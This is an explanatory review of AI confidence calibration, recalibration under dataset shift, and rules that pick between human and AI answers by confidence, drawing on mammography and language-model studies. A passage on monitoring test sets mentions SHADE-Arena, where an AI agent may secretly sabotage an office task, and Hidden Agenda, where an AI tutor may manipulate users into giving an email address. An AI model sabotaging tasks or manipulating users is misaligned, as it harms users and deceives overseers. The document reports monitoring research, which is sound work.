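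A model's internal probabilities can mislead when it reasons before answering. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) points out that writing that the answer should be C biases the probability the model then gives to "C" as its final answer. That probability can be high even if the reasoning was wrong.

Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If 8 of 10 answers are "malignant", the confidence is 80%. This takes more computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain. But agreement may remain more reliable than internal probabilities when the cases change. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested an agreement-based method on maths questions in languages other than those used to fit it. The method's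 calibration error averaged 0.08, compared with 0.14 for internal probabilities.

### How recalibration works

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression each use an AI's past scores and the correct answers to fit a function that converts new scores into more accurate probabilities.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a single number, T, before applying softmax. The fitting procedure chooses the T that maximizes the probability the AI assigns to the correct answers on past cases. With two options, this scaling divides the log-odds by T. An AI that reports 98% has odds of 49 to 1, so a T of 2 takes the square root and reduces the odds to 7 to 1, or 87.5%. Temperature scaling never changes the AI's answer, because the largest logit stays the largest.

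Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds a second, so it can also correct an AI that labels cases malignant too often. The correction can change the AI's answer when the original probability was close to 50%.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. Suppose an AI was right on 55% of cases scored 0.6, 75% of cases scored 0.7 and 65% of cases scored 0.8. The last two results are in the wrong order, so the method merges the two groups. If they are the same size, both scores become 70%. Isotonic regression can correct more complicated errors than the other two methods, but it needs more data and creates ties.

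Chuan Guo and colleagues popularised temperature scaling in 2017 as a remedy for poorly calibrated neural networks. For years afterwards, most researchers tested recalibration on cases from the same source as those used to fit it, according to Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*. An influential 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues was an exception. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), it showed that calibration gets worse when the cases change, even where accuracy partly holds up.

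### When a disease becomes rarer

The simplest kind of shift is a change in prevalence. Sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, but the proportion who are sick has changed.

Suppose an AI is calibrated on 500 sick and 500 healthy patients, and it gives a 0.8 probability of disease to 200 of the sick and 50 of the healthy. Of these 250 patients, 80% are sick. The AI is then used on 100 sick and 900 healthy patients. It gives the same score to the same share of each group, 40 sick patients and 90 healthy ones. Only 31% of the patients scored 0.8 are now sick.

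*ARMD-Predict* (2026), which describes a system for predicting antibiotic resistance, makes this correction with log-odds:

local log-odds = AI's log-odds − log-odds of training prevalence + log-odds of local prevalence

A score of 0.8 has odds of 4. The training prevalence of 50% has odds of 1 and the local prevalence of 10% has odds of 1/9, so the corrected odds are 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, which is a probability of 31%. The AI's answer changes from "disease" with 80% confidence to "healthy" with 69% confidence.

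Correcting only the AI's score can make the higher-confidence rule worse. Suppose a doctor who has allowed for the 10% prevalence says "healthy" with 75% confidence. With the uncorrected score, the rule chooses the AI's answer, "disease". With the corrected score, both answers are "healthy". But if the doctor's and the AI's evidence are independent, the AI's evidence multiplies the doctor's odds of disease by 4, giving 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, or a 57% chance, so "disease" is the better answer. The uncorrected comparison works in this case because it counts the local prevalence only once. If the doctor had already considered everything the AI saw, the chance of disease would still be 25%, and the rule would wrongly choose the uncorrected AI's answer.

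A language model may have no training prevalence for a particular task. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) estimates the prevalence such a model implicitly assumes by averaging its predicted probabilities over a sample of cases.

### When the inputs or the right answers change

A change in the mix of cases can make an AI less well calibrated even if it performs as before on each kind of case. Suppose that when an AI reports 80% confidence, it is right on 90% of images from one scanner and 60% of images from another. If two-thirds of the images come from the first scanner, the AI is right 80% of the time overall and looks calibrated. If the hospital retires the first scanner, the AI will be right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. This follows from Nalisnick and colleagues' point that calibration depends on how the cases are grouped.

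New inputs can also be unlike anything in the training data. A classifier has to divide 100% confidence among the answers it was trained to give, so it can assign nearly all of it to one answer even when its training provides no good basis for judging the image.

In other cases the inputs stay the same, but the right answers change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives updated safety criteria as an example. A post that a moderation system correctly allowed last year may break this year's rules. The system's confidence that the post is acceptable will stay the same, while a human moderator who has read the new rules can change her mind.

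### How shift makes the wrong party win

Suppose a human answers two-option questions, always with 75% confidence, and is right 75% of the time. An AI reports 90% confidence on half of the questions and 60% on the rest, and its errors are independent of the human's. Then a new scanner makes the AI less accurate but leaves its reported confidence unchanged.

| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
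| AI's accuracy when it reports 90% | 90% | 65% |
| AI's accuracy when it reports 60% | 60% | 55% |
| AI's overall accuracy | 75% | 60% |
| Human's accuracy | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of the higher-confidence rule | 82.5% | 70% |
| How often the AI is right when it wins a disagreement | 75% | 38% |

The rule is much more accurate than either the human or the AI alone on the old scanner, but less accurate than the human alone on the new one. When the two disagree and the AI reports 90% confidence, the rule still chooses the AI's decision, although the human is now right in most of these cases. These disagreements also rise from 30% to 42.5% of the cases where the AI reports 90% confidence, because the AI's extra mistakes often contradict a human who is right.

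Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, analyse a similar choice between two AI models. They prove that, leaving aside the cost of running the second model, the best choice is the model more likely to be right on the case. Comparing reported confidence is a sound substitute only if both reports estimate those chances well. A wrong choice lowers the chance of being right by the difference between the two. In the example, the rule loses 10 points on half of the questions, so it ends up 5 points below the human overall.

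A change in the cases does less harm when it affects the human and the AI equally. If blurry scans made both 10 points less accurate at every confidence level, the more confident one would still be more likely to be right. But a person's confidence can also change when their accuracy doesn't. A radiologist might feel less sure about images from an unfamiliar scanner while reading them as accurately as before. The comparison would then favor the AI too often, even if the AI's calibration hadn't changed.

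### Medical AI at new sites

In mammography, an AI's scores can depend heavily on the equipment. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The AI scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more suspicious images. The table shows its typical score for cancers found at screening and the share of cancers it flagged, first with one threshold for all devices and then with a separate threshold for each.

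| Device | Median score for cancers found at screening | Cancers flagged, shared threshold | Cancers flagged, own threshold | Cancers found by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 75 | 90.5% | 87.8% | 83.8% |
| GE | 74 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 95.2% |
| Philips | 28 | 65.7% | 77.1% | 94.3% |

The best threshold for Siemens images was 37. On Philips images, that threshold would have cleared more than half of the cancers that radiologists had found. In each of these disagreements, the radiologists would have been right and the AI's low score would have wrongly suggested a normal image. The comparison favours the radiologists, because most of the known cancers are ones they detected. It also includes only 35 cancers on Philips images. Still, the AI's scores fell sharply on that device, and there was no sign that the radiologists did worse.

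Knowing which device took the images isn't enough to predict the direction of the error. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, tested three AI systems on Swedish mammograms from GE and Philips machines. When they set the thresholds on GE images and applied them to Philips images, false positives rose by 63% to 442%. These systems therefore flagged too many Philips images, whereas the one in Switzerland flagged too few.

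Scores can also drift over time. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for Google's mammography AI using images from 2016. In 2023 they ran it at 12 London sites belonging to two screening services, without letting it affect patients' care. The AI flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Yet it still ranked breasts with cancer above those without as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98 in both periods. The problem was mainly that the scores had shifted along the scale, which recalibration can fix. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

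A software update can undo local calibration. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a UK programme in which an AI flagged 48.3% of women at the vendor's threshold and 13.0% after local calibration. The rate then roughly tripled when the mammography machines received new software. Updating the AI also changes its scores. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a newer version gave the highest possible score to 58 of 737 cancers that the older version had scored lower, and gave a lower score to 11 that had previously received the highest.

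Sometimes the AI also becomes worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones, which recalibration can't fix. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* tested an AI for diabetic eye disease on a new set of images. The share of serious cases it caught fell from 92.7% to 35.0%, and its AUROC for detecting them fell from 0.984 to 0.795.

Scores can also become far too extreme. Researchers measure this with the calibration slope, the number they would multiply the log-odds by to fit the outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal. The models in *MRI-derived deep-feature model for differentiating stage I endometrial carcinoma* had slopes close to 1 in training but between 0.13 and 0.84 at a second hospital. With a slope of 0.13 and no other error, a reported 95% should be about 59%.

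An AI's confidence doesn't always become less reliable at a new hospital. In *An artificial intelligence model to detect abnormal ejection fraction*, an AI that detects weak heart function from chest scans kept a stable calibration score at another institution. But good results at the original hospital don't show which systems will do well elsewhere. *MVC-Bench* (Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues, 2026) ranked seven calibration methods on familiar medical images and again on images from new sources. Across 30 such comparisons, the average correlation between the two rankings was −0.06, so the first ranking was almost no help in predicting the second.

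### Language models on harder questions

For language models, cases commonly shift in difficulty. Michael and colleagues asked 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to guess when a person of a given sex and current age would die. The models also gave the probability that each guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age at death. The researchers compared these figures with official US life tables.

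For guesses within one year, the models averaged 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, called the hard-easy effect. Recalibrating a model on easy questions would raise its confidence, so it could become even more overconfident on hard ones. The five reasoning models were much better calibrated than the other six, with an average calibration error of 0.037 compared with 0.150.

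Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 41 financial questions. Each model answered first from a folder of only the relevant documents, then from a full folder that also included irrelevant ones. Accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points across six models. The table covers answers that two of these models gave with at least 90% confidence.

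| Model and folder | Share of answers at 90% or above | Average confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, relevant documents | 123 of 123 | 98.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full folder | 118 of 123 | 98.4% | 81.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, relevant documents | 97 of 123 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, full folder | 81 of 118 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

An analyst who was 90% confident, and right 90% of the time at that level, would be overruled in almost every disagreement with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence barely changed between folders, so recalibration could correct its average confidence, but its scores would still be almost constant. Fable 5, whose confidence varied more, was well calibrated with the smaller folder but somewhat overconfident with the full one. The automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong because of their wording, so both models' true overconfidence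 was probably smaller than measured.

Replacing a model with a newer one is another kind of shift. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored models by the average squared error of their stated confidence, where lower is better. Guessing among four options and always reporting 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, even though it is newer than the Gemini 2.5 models. A conversion table made for one model shouldn't be reused for its successor.

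Discrimination varies between models too. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), the AUROC was 0.919 for GPT-5 and 0.644 for the smaller GPT-5 nano. The GPT-5 figure is imprecise because the model gave only about six wrong answers.

Training can make a language model's confidence more reliable on unfamiliar questions. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to give calibrated confidence before and after they reason. On two new sets of questions, their calibration error was lower than with the best method that asks for confidence only once, but their confidence still didn't fully match their accuracy. Temperature scaling alone may not be enough. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), it only partly reduced the overconfidence of one small model, Mistral-7B, on unfamiliar questions.

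### What each remedy needs

Local recalibration needs graded cases from the new conditions, which can be slow to collect. The Swiss programme found about five cancers per 1,000 mammograms, so finding 100 cancers would take almost 20,000 mammograms. Some missed cancers appear only years later, and Kelly and colleagues' main study followed women for 39 months.

Some corrections need less information. The prevalence formula requires only the old and new prevalence, and Kelly and colleagues adjusted their thresholds based mainly on how many women the AI flagged. Both methods depend on the AI still separating sick from healthy patients well. When it doesn't, even full recalibration may not restore its performance. Recalibrating the eye disease system with local labels raised its agreement with the correct grades from 0.455 to 0.583, where 1 is perfect, but it had scored 0.873 on its original data.

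An organisation can detect unfamiliar inputs without knowing the right answers, so it can start on the first day. The simplest method is to record the scanner model and software version with every image. If nobody has checked the AI on that combination, the organisation can use the radiologist's answer instead of comparing confidence. More elaborate methods lower the AI's confidence on images that differ from its training data. Roschewitz and colleagues tested one of these methods on real shifts and found large gains on one mammography dataset but worse calibration in some other tests.

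A simpler technique did better in the same study. It added photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, to the cases used for recalibration. This improved calibration across eight image tasks when the cases changed, but often worsened it on familiar cases. It also didn't help with averages of several models, for which recalibrating each model before averaging worked best. None of these methods can detect a change in the right answers when the inputs look the same.

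Monitoring past disagreements is the most direct check, because it measures how often the rule picks the right party. It can also reveal a change in the human's confidence or in the right answers. In the scanner example, the AI was right in only 38% of the disagreements where the rule chose it. About 70 such disagreements with known outcomes would be enough to put that figure two standard errors below 50%. Collecting them would take about 330 cases, but only those 70 would need to be graded.

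An organisation can track how often the human and the AI disagree before it knows who was right. A sudden rise is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which of them has become less accurate. Small samples also make it hard to distinguish real drift from chance. Kelly and colleagues saw large week-to-week swings in both the AI's and the human readers' results. Outcomes may also be missing for the disagreements that matter. If the rule clears a patient whom the radiologist wanted to recall, a missed cancer may not be discovered until much later, so the programme would need to follow up some of the patients it cleared.

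## What happened when the rule chose between a person and an AI?

Few researchers have tested the higher-confidence rule on a person and an AI, and the gains depended heavily on how evenly matched the two were. In a simulated robot task where both were right about 70% of the time, the rule was apparently right about 75% of the time. When a language model was 19 percentage points more accurate than lay people, the best version of the rule got only four more of 952 questions right than the model alone. In a test on image labelling, the rule did better when confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, but the reported results don't show whether the rule beats the better party on average.

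### A formula for combined accuracy

Li and Steyvers's formula predicts how accurate the calibrated comparison should be. In its simplest version, the person is calibrated and always has the same confidence, while the AI's confidence varies. On the log-odds scale, the AI's confidence follows one bell curve when it is right and another, of the same width but centred lower, when it is wrong. The distance between the two centres, divided by the curves' standard deviation, is d. A d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76, and a d of 2 to 0.92.

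The more confident this AI is, the more likely it is to be right. At some level of confidence, the switch point, its chance of being right equals the person's. The calibrated comparison uses the person's answer below the switch point and the AI's answer above it. If the person's accuracy is c and the AI's is θ, then

combined accuracy = c × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]

where

r = (log-odds of c − log-odds of θ) / d − d/2

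Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that fall below it. The first square bracket is the share of cases that go to the person, who gets a fraction c of them right. The last term is the share of cases where the AI's answer is right and falls above the switch point.

Here is the formula applied to a person who is always 75% confident and right 75% of the time, paired with two different AIs.

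| | AI with 75% accuracy, d = 1 | AI with 70% accuracy, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| r | −0.50 | −0.87 |
| AI's right answers below the switch point | 31% | 19% |
| AI's wrong answers below the switch point | 69% | 87% |
| Cases that go to the person | 40% | 39% |
| AI's accuracy on the cases it keeps | 87% | 94% |
| Combined accuracy | 82% | 86% |

The less accurate AI is the better partner because it has low confidence in most of its mistakes, so the person gets a chance to correct them. Li and Steyvers call this an inversion scenario. It does not occur if the person does no better than guessing, because the best policy is then to always follow the AI, so only the AI's accuracy matters.

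The formula assumes that the person is just as accurate when the AI is unsure as when it is sure. The gain depends on this form of independence. In the first column, suppose the person is right on only 65% of the cases below the switch point, because cases that are hard for the AI tend to be hard for her too. She can still be right 75% of the time overall if she does better on the rest. Combined accuracy then falls from 82% to 78%. If she is right on only 57% of the cases below the switch point, the gain disappears.

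When a person's confidence varies, Li and Steyvers average the formula over the range of confidence the person reports. The full version requires only four numbers: the AI's accuracy, its d, and the mean and spread of the person's calibrated confidence.

### The test on distorted photographs

Li and Steyvers compared the formula's predictions with real answers from ImageNet-16H, the collection of distorted photographs. They paired each person with 20 versions of the image classifiers. For each pair, they recalibrated the person's and the classifier's confidence on the 200 images the person had labelled. They then drew 2,000 images at random from the same 200, with repeats, and recorded how often comparing the recalibrated confidence led to a right answer.

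The paper reports 4,000 pairs, which would take 200 people, but it also reports that 145 people labelled the images, which would make only 2,900 pairs. The total of 28,997 labels fits 145 people labelling 200 images each, so the figure of 4,000 is probably a mistake.

Predicted and observed accuracy had a correlation of 0.92, which is weaker support for the formula than it sounds. Some people and classifiers were far more accurate than others, so almost any formula that predicts higher accuracy for better pairs would correlate strongly with observed accuracy. The correlation would also be just as high if the formula always overestimated accuracy by the same amount.

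After adjusting for the accuracy of both the person and the AI, pairs did better when either one's confidence discriminated better. The estimated effect of the AI's discrimination was 0.07, compared with 0.15 when Li and Steyvers ran the same analysis on the formula's predictions, so better discrimination by the AI helped about half as much as the formula predicted. If they entered AUROC on its usual scale, an increase in the AI's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.80 would go with a gain of 0.7 percentage points.

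A more serious weakness is that the researchers fitted the recalibration on the same images they used to test it. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time no matter how confident it is, and its 200 images fall evenly into ten confidence bins of 20. By chance, it will score above 75% in some bins and below 75% in others. If a rule chooses the AI in the bins where it scored above 75%, and a person who is 75% accurate in every bin for the rest, the rule will appear to be right about 79% of the time on those images, but it would be right only 75% of the time on new ones. The real classifiers' scores were probably less evenly spread, so the distortion may have been smaller, but drawing 2,000 images from the same 200 doesn't remove it.

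Li and Steyvers also don't report how often the rule beat the better member of each pair, or by how much on average. Their test therefore supports the claim that discrimination matters, but it isn't evidence of complementarity.

In their companion paper, Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people to watch three-second animations of moving coloured dots and say which colour was most common. An AI gave each person its answer and confidence. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones, and inversions also occurred in this experiment. But the people chose whose answer to use, so the experiment doesn't measure how well a fixed rule would have done.

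### Choosing between two robots

Nguyen and colleagues tested the raw version of the rule on a task with two options. Each of 100 people steered two simulated robots through a narrow doorway, one after the other. The robots differed only in how quickly they responded to commands, and the person had to say which was quicker. People rated their confidence from 1 to 4, saw an AI's answer and confidence on the same scale, and could then change their minds. Each person did 100 trials, which took about an hour.

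The software made the task harder after two right answers in a row, by shrinking the difference in delay by 20 milliseconds, and easier after a wrong answer, by increasing it by the same amount. This keeps nearly everyone at about 70% accuracy.

The researchers simulated the "AI" rather than training one, and it never observed the robots. They had first asked 100 other people to do the task without help. They fixed the AI's accuracy at 70% and drew its confidence at random from what those people had reported on trials of the same difficulty. One version used reports from people whose confidence had an AUROC of at least 0.65, and the other used reports from people at 0.55 or below.

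This design gave the rule unusually good conditions. The person and the AI were about equally accurate, and the AI never saw the robots, so it couldn't be misled by the same movements as the person. Its confidence also came from human ratings, so a 3 from the AI meant roughly the same as a 3 from a person. In those respects, the experiment was more like Koriat's pairs of strangers than like a person working with a real AI.

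The researchers also left out 20 of the 100 people, either because they were right less than 65% of the time or because they gave the same confidence rating on more than 95 trials. Such exclusions are normal in studies of confidence, but an organisation that used the rule would have to deal with staff like these, and comparing confidence works worst for them.

The main comparison covers only the trials on which the person and the AI disagreed. With the better-discriminating AI, the rule was right on 64.3% of these trials, and people's final decisions were right on 60.2%. If a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, they disagree on 42% of trials, so a 4-point advantage on those trials raises overall accuracy by about 1.7 points.

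Nguyen and colleagues give a second figure for the rule with this AI, 75.0%, without explaining why it is higher. The difference would make sense if the second figure covered all trials. Two independent parties who are each 70% accurate are both right on 49% of trials, and choosing correctly in 64.3% of their disagreements would bring the total to 76%. On that reading, the rule beat both the person and the AI by about 5 points. With the poorly discriminating AI, the corresponding figure was 70.5%, so the rule gained almost nothing.

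The rule also beat a Thompson sampling bandit, an algorithm that tries both parties and increasingly follows the one that has been right more often. The bandit was easy to beat here because it can do little better than choose at random when the parties are equally accurate.

The researchers directly compared the rule with the better party only for the poorly discriminating AI. They matched this AI's answers with those of every participant who faced the same difference in delay, and found that the better party did slightly better than the rule. They report a t statistic of −1.15 with 1,716 degrees of freedom and a p-value below 0.001, but that t statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.25, so either the reported t statistic or the reported p-value must be wrong. If the t statistic is correct, the difference could easily be due to chance.

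Their other tests probably overstate the certainty too. The main comparison has 4,828 degrees of freedom, which means it treated individual trials as separate pieces of evidence, although the trials came from only 80 people.

### GPT-5-mini and lay raters

The test with the widest range of questions supplied the last row of the earlier table on how often the rule must pick correctly. It used 1,586 questions in eight sets. Five sets covered one type of question each: facts that require a web search, long stories, reasoning puzzles, graduate-level science and very hard exam questions. The other three contained transcripts of AI assistants, and the task was to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously.

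The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers recruited 420 people online with experience rating AI answers but no particular expertise in the subjects. Three people answered each question and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the majority answer counted as the human one. The researchers used 40% of the questions to recalibrate the human and AI confidence scores by isotonic regression and kept the remaining 952 questions for testing.

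Recalibration worked well. The table also gives the Brier score, or average squared error. Lower is better on both measures.

| | Calibration error before | Calibration error after | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.182 | 0.077 | 0.211 | 0.174 |
| People | 0.158 | 0.038 | 0.253 | 0.222 |

The people's answers were right almost exactly half the time, so reporting 50% on every question would have scored 0.250. Their original confidence scored slightly worse than that, and their recalibrated confidence only modestly better. Human confidence therefore added little information to the comparison, even though recalibration had made it well calibrated.

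The researchers tried several ways to choose between the two answers. The one they call "compare" is the calibrated comparison. Another, which *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had also used, sets a threshold for the AI's confidence and uses the human answer whenever the AI's confidence is below it. A third combines the two, using the human answer only if the AI's confidence is both below the threshold and lower than the people's. A fourth uses two thresholds.

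The table gives the results for all 952 questions and for 122 of them on which the AI had low confidence.

| Method | All 952 questions | 122 low-confidence questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 49.9% | 35.2% |
| AI alone | 68.9% | 37.7% |
| One threshold | 69.2% | 40.2% |
| Two thresholds | 69.3% | 36.1% |
| One threshold plus comparison | 69.3% | 41.8% |
| Perfect choice | 77.8% | 53.3% |

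The researchers' accuracy tables don't include the higher-confidence rule without a threshold, so the closest available result is for the combined method. On the full set, the combined method got 660 questions right, compared with 656 for the AI alone. On the low-confidence questions, it got 51 right, compared with 46 for the AI alone.

A gain of four questions in 952 could easily be luck. The researchers estimate that if the true gain were this small, a test of this size would detect it only 5.4% of the time, barely better than the 5% from ignoring the data and reporting a gain at random one time in twenty. They had calculated beforehand that they needed about 1,500 questions to detect even the larger gain found in earlier work. The 69.3% figure also comes from the best of several methods, picked after seeing the results, which tends to favour lucky ones.

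The evidence from the 122 low-confidence questions isn't much stronger. For majority answers, none of the differences between methods was statistically significant. For individual people's answers, the researchers report that the combined decisions had 2.6 times the AI's odds of being right. That is hard to reconcile with the raw accuracies, which differed by less than 2 percentage points.

Two features of the experiment may have distorted the human results. People could use the internet and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely exclusively on AI, so some of their answers may not have been independent of AI. On the graduate-level science questions, the correct answer was always the first option. People chose the first option 38% of the time on those questions and 21% of the time on other multiple-choice questions, which suggests that some of them noticed the pattern.

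### Why confidence found so few of the AI's mistakes

People were right and the AI was wrong on 85 of the 952 questions, or 8.9%. Those are the only questions on which choosing the human answer helps. The best method chose the human answer on nine of them. Since it got four more questions right overall than the AI alone, it must also have replaced about five right AI answers with wrong human ones.

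The AI's average recalibrated confidence shows why it missed the other 76.

| Who was right | Questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 390 | 81% |
| Only the AI | 266 | 77% |
| Only the people | 85 | 65% |
| Neither | 211 | 52% |

The AI's confidence partly reflected how hard a question was for anyone, so sending people the questions it was least confident about mostly gave them questions they would also get wrong. On the questions where people could have helped, the AI was usually confident enough that the rule kept its decision. Even a threshold tuned on the test questions themselves would have reached only 69.5%, and adding the people's confidence didn't raise that limit.

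An AI can therefore have a good AUROC and still be a poor guide to when a person should overrule it. AUROC doesn't take the person into account, but the rule has to separate cases where only the AI is right from cases where only the person is right.

On the three sets of suspicious-behaviour transcripts, the AI's confidence was not useful for either purpose. The researchers tried 39 ways of measuring it, including versions with recalibration, and the highest AUROC was 0.52. In SHADE-Arena, one of these sets, an AI agent carries out an ordinary office task and may secretly sabotage something as it works. GPT-5-mini was right on 57.8% of the test transcripts and the people were right on 42.2%. Always choosing correctly between them would have given 79.7% accuracy, the largest possible gain in any of the eight sets, but the confidence-based methods produced no gain.

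In Hidden Agenda, a set of transcripts in which an AI tutor may be trying to manipulate its user, the researchers noticed that people caught social tricks, such as coaxing out an email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links. The type of threat would have been a better guide to whose answer to use than the person's or the AI's confidence.

In another condition, people saw the AI's two most likely answers before responding to the low-confidence questions, but this help didn't improve the final decisions either. Their accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, the rise was only 5 points and could have been chance. Agreeing with the AI more often when it is right raises people's accuracy but doesn't correct any of the AI's mistakes. The best combined score with this help was again 69.3%.

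### Why the robot task and the GPT-5-mini test gave different results

The table applies the earlier disagreement calculation to both tests. The robot figures are approximate because they depend on the assumption that the person and the AI make independent errors and are each 70% accurate.

| | Robot task, better-discriminating AI | GPT-5-mini, threshold plus comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in accuracy | About 0 points | 19 points |
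| Cases where exactly one party is right | 42% | 37% |
| Better party right in those cases | 50% | 76% |
| Rule right in those cases | 64% | 77% |
| Gain over the better party | 5 to 6 points | 0.4 points |
| Gain from perfect choices | 21 points | 8.9 points |

The method chose correctly more often in the GPT-5-mini test than the rule did in the robot task, but it gained far less. If the rule had chosen correctly 64% of the time with GPT-5-mini and the lay raters, as it did in the robot task, it would have scored about 4 points below the AI alone.

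A small gap in accuracy between the person and the AI isn't enough for the rule to help, though. In Hidden Agenda, people were right 83.3% of the time and the AI 81.7%, and choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have scored 93.3%. The threshold-plus-comparison method scored 81.7%, the same as the AI, because the AI's confidence didn't indicate which of its answers were wrong. In the robot task, too, the gain nearly vanished when the AI's confidence came from people whose confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

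The rule can still help when the accuracy gap between the person and the AI is larger, if their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well. On the web-search questions, the AI was right 86.7% of the time and the people 69.4%, but the combined method reached 88.3%. Three of the combined method's four extra right answers came from this set. Every question in the set that people got right and the AI got wrong could be answered with a single search. The AI did better on questions that required linking several facts.

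Li and Steyvers's pairs are harder to categorize because they included strong and weak classifiers and people of widely different ability. An average over all of them would mix well-matched pairs with pairs in which one party could contribute little.

### What experts add

There is less evidence with experts, and most of it tests something slightly different. In the closest case, *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, clinicians examined scans of 100 fetuses, half of whom lacked the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. They gave a diagnosis and a confidence from 0% to 100%. For clinicians with more than five years' experience, the final score was the plain average of the AI's probability and the clinician's confidence. If confidence in a "normal" diagnosis counts as a low probability of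 disease, this average always gives the answer of whichever was more confident.

Alone, the senior clinicians were right 96.8% of the time and the AI 97%, while the combination was right 98.1% of the time. The rule should produce an improvement like this when the two parties are nearly equally accurate, but the gain over the AI is only about one case in 100. The AI's 97% is also an average over several sets of scans, so the comparison isn't exact.

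For less experienced clinicians, who were right only 90.1% of the time, the researchers gave the AI's probability a weight of 0.7 and the clinician's confidence a weight of 0.3. With those weights, even a completely certain clinician can't overrule an AI that is more than about 71% confident. Weighting is a crude way to adapt the rule to a gap in accuracy, but it requires only a rough idea of who is more accurate.

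Combining an expert's judgment with that of a much stronger AI can still improve accuracy if the weight on each one's confidence is learned from data. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024), language models were clearly better than neuroscientists at a test based on abstracts from a neuroscience journal, but adding a human to a team of models improved the team's accuracy every time. The method used past answers to fit a weight for each member's confidence, so unlike the fixed rule, it could learn to give the weaker member's confidence less influence.

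Knowledge of the subject may also settle disagreements better than confidence does. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people who revised their answers to quiz questions after seeing answers from two AI systems. In cases where the answers conflicted and at least one was right, teams that used their own knowledge of the subject were right 90.9% of the time, and teams that went by confidence alone were right 54.5% of the time. The second figure could come from only 11 choices, 6 of them right. Teams may also have relied on confidence when they knew nothing about the question, so those cases were probably harder.

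Another alternative is the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a second expert breaks ties between the first person and the AI without seeing the AI's answer. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this with showing the AI's answer to the first person and letting them decide. It reanalysed 10 datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, including dermatologists' judgements of skin lesions and endoscopists' judgements of growths in the bowel. The tree was more accurate by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, depending on the dataset.

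| When the person and the AI disagreed | Right if the first person decides after seeing the AI's answer | Right if a second person breaks the tie |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right (21% of all cases) | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong (13% of all cases) | 80% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's answer mostly kept their own, whether or not the AI was right. The tiebreaker, a second person, was much better than they were at accepting the AI's right answers and much worse at rejecting its wrong ones. Over all disagreements, the tiebreaker was right about 62% of the time, the same as always following the AI. On average, this was better than people did when they used the AI's advice themselves. To beat both the tiebreaker and the AI in these datasets, a comparison of confidence would have had to be right in more than 62% of disagreements, but the reanalysis didn't test one.

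### What stronger models change

GPT-5-mini was a small model when OpenAI released it in 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. A stronger AI makes the rule's task harder if the people stay the same. For example, if a new model correctly answered half of the questions GPT-5-mini got wrong, including half of the 85 that only the people got right, there would be only about 42 of those 85 left that the people got right and the AI got wrong.

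| | GPT-5-mini | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| AI accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| Questions only the people get right | 8.9% | 4.5% |
| Correct picks needed to beat the AI | Over 76% | Over 90% |

The rule would then have to pick correctly nine times in ten just to match the AI, and perfect choices would add less than 5 points. With good recalibration, the comparison would do little harm because it would almost always follow the AI. Comparing raw confidence would be riskier, because overconfident people could overrule an AI that was nearly always right.

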